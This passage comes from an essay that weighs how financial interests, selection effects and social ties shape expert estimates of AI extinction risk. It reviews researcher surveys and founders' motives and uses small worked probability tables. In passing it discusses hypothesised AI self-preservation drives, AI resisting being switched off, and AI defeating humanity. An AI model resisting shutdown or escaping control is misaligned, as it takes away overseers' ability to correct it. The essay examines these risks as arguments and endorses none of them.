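A stronger suspicion is that the founders took the danger as a reason to build AI themselves. Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and said a year later that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. A few months later he told Elon Musk that if someone was going to build it anyway, it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first, and they founded OpenAI that December. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI, partly because they disagreed with its leaders about safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021.

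Each group thought it would be more careful than its rivals. Any one of them could be right, but each new company also added a competitor to the race Amodei had feared. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20%, and a careful company would cut it to 15% if it led the field.

| Chance that the careful company leads | Expected reduction in risk | Added risk from a faster race | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
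| 1 in 2 | 2.5 points | 2 points | 0.5 points safer |
| 1 in 3 | 1.7 points | 2 points | 0.3 points more dangerous |

A founder who expects to become very rich and famous has an obvious reason to believe the first row. This doesn't require anyone to lie, because the figures are so uncertain that an honest person could choose either row. Motivated reasoning is a greater concern for the claim "we should build it" than for "it is dangerous", because people who already wanted to build AI had little reason to invent a danger but a strong reason to decide that the danger required them to go ahead.

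Employees face the same choice on a smaller scale, and people who agree about the danger disagree about whether employees should quit. Alexander supports a global pause but opposes what he calls "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). He thinks a pause probably won't happen, and that survival may then depend on careful people inside the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts that the world should prepare for there being no pause. But he thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that resignations plainly help to raise the alarm. Alexander's argument could still be right even though employees with valuable shares will find it easier to accept.

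### Who becomes worried, and who answers surveys

Safety researchers have interests too. Donors who worry about AI fund much of the research on AI safety, and a researcher who decided the danger was negligible would struggle to keep a job that they fund. Stating a high p(doom) can also signal loyalty to colleagues, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggested.

Selection probably matters more than money. People who find the argument for AI risk convincing go to work on it, and the unconvinced do something else, so a poll of safety researchers will show great concern whether or not the argument is good. A Harvard event on AI risk shows how large this effect can be. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median audience member arrived with a p(doom) between 40% and 60%. The median in a survey of AI researchers that used a similar question was 5%. The wording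 and dates also differed, but most of the gap was probably due to who chose to attend.

That survey is the largest of its kind. Katja Grace and her colleagues wrote to people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and about 15% of them, 2,778 people, answered in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave more than a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future. On the most general wording, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a few very high answers pulled it up.

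A much higher response rate among worried people would be a serious problem. Suppose half of the answers came from them. If they were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up a third of the people contacted, and if they were four times as likely, a fifth. Selection on this scale would change the headline figure, but a large minority of AI researchers would still see a substantial danger. Grace's team also tried to limit selection by saying little about the questions beforehand, and it found no sign of a large bias.

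The views of people who don't answer a survey are very hard to check. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom tried after a smaller survey in 2012 and 2013, described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. They chose 28 people who had not answered and pressed them by personal email to respond. Only three did, and all three expected human-level AI earlier than the average of their groups. Three answers are too few to support a conclusion, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, had refused to take part because he considered the questionnaire biased and a waste of time.

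The answers to Grace's survey also show how unsettled respondents' opinions are. The median estimate was 10% for extinction caused by people's inability to control AI, but 5% for extinction caused by AI in any way, even though the second event includes the first. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but a group with firm views would not have produced this result.

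AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that critics underestimate the surveys, which Grace ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents, and over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. Repeated results like these are good evidence that the worry is common among AI researchers, but much weaker evidence that it is justified, because the researchers have no special training in forecasting and badly underestimated the progress of their own field.

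### Does learning the arguments make people worry?

If sceptics had never heard the case for AI risk, their lack of concern would be weak evidence against that case. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts on how much they knew about it. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading conference, and 111 (10%) answered. They rated their knowledge of several technical terms and their agreement with nine statements.

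Most respondents (63%) knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that staying switched on and acquiring resources would be useful to machines with very different goals. A third knew little or nothing about the alignment problem itself. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought these risks were generally overstated.

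| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Field suggests that better communication of the basic ideas would help. That would follow if learning the arguments made people worry, but people who are already worried may be the ones who read about AI risk. Similarly, people who can explain what a rising sign is are more likely than most to believe in astrology. The most worried respondents had a knowledge gap too, since they knew slightly less about some standard machine learning methods.

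The sample can't distinguish between these explanations, because the averages imply that only about seven safety researchers rated the statements, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, to which Field belonged. His survey is good evidence that many AI experts have not studied the case for extinction risk, so their low estimates shouldn't count as a considered rejection of it.

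### The sceptics' own reasons

Some sceptics also have money at stake. LeCun would find it harder to raise funds if investors thought his products might kill people. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who argue that the case for doom is unfalsifiable, founded Mechanize, a company whose goal is to automate most human work.

Their argument deserves an answer whatever they earn from rejecting the danger. They complain that writers such as Yudkowsky predict disaster only from machines far more capable than any that exist, so nothing present systems do could count against the prediction. The objection is strong against anyone who treats bad behaviour by AI as proof of danger and good behaviour as proof that the AI is hiding something, because if bad behaviour is evidence of danger, good behaviour must be some evidence against it. In the earlier example, the 2026 incidents tripled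 the odds that the people who feared a loss of control were right. Had there been no incidents, those odds should have halved, because these people would have given a 40% chance of no incidents and sceptics 80%.

Parts of the argument that AI will cause human extinction can be tested before any catastrophe. Bensinger and colleagues argue that advanced AI will pursue goals and that these will very probably be the wrong ones. Researchers can look for both tendencies in weaker systems. Only the last step, in which such an AI defeats humanity, can't be tested safely, just as no one could safely test the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

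Sceptics also learn from their friends. The writer Richard Hanania says in *Pinker on alignment and intelligence* that he knew two of the cleverest critics of AI alarm before he began to investigate the subject, and that talking to them naturally shifted his views. He is unusually frank about this, and the same process must have influenced many people on both sides.

Others would rather not think about the question at all. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has described this kind of reluctance in himself. It is easy to indulge and may affect far more people than commercial interest does. A person who accepted a 10% chance of extinction within a decade might have to reconsider a career or a plan to have children.

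### What a motive can show

In his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski defended judging an idea partly by the people who hold it. If strangers in robes came to the door and announced that a spaceship was on its way, he argued, few of us would feel obliged to refute them point by point. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) addressed the arguments about AI separately from how the people who believe them look to outsiders.

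Cegłowski's shortcut saves time when nobody can check every strange claim. It works badly here because both sides have interests, and because the people who are worried now include some of the most respected scientists in the field. It also can't show that an argument is wrong. If someone argues that a machine with almost any goal would resist being switched off, a critic can look for a mistake in the reasoning or test the claim on a real system, and the person's motives won't change the result.

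A bare number is different, because accepting it means trusting the person who gives it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the evidence, properly weighed, supports an extinction risk above 10%. An expert then says that it does. If the expert is right, there was a 90% chance they would say so. How much the reader's 20% should change depends on how often the expert would say the same thing if the evidence didn't support it.

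| Chance the expert would say so even if the evidence did not support it | Reader's belief afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 69% |
| 60% | 27% |
| 90% | 20% |

In the last row, the expert's motive is so strong that the statement carries no information, so the reader's belief returns to the original 20% but does not fall below it. Showing that someone had a reason to exaggerate removes some or all of the support their word provided, but it is not evidence that the danger is small. The same table applies to a sceptic who has a product to sell and says the risk is close to zero.

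Statements that go against a person's interests or sympathies deserve more weight. Coxon's resignation and Williams's concessions to a side he doubts are more informative than a company's press release or a sceptical founder's blog post. It is hard to tell whether Hubinger's statements serve his interests. His employer might benefit from a reputation for building powerful machines, but it could lose a great deal if governments believed him.

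Astronomers also benefit from public fear of asteroids, since it pays for telescopes. Few people worried about this motive with 2024 YR4, because three centres had calculated the probability independently from published observations. Nobody can check Hubinger's 10% that way, and the policies at stake are much more expensive. A 10% risk would easily justify the $10 trillion restriction in the earlier example, which broke even at about 0.6%.

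Hubinger's estimate may turn out to be right, but as a bare number it can't pass the first test, and neither can the sceptics' near-zero estimates. The warnings have few downsides and probably pass the second test, but a ban on superintelligence would need better evidence about the size of the risk. On the third test, Pinker was slow to revise his view of AI progress, and his opponents have not yet said clearly what good behaviour by AI would persuade them to worry less.
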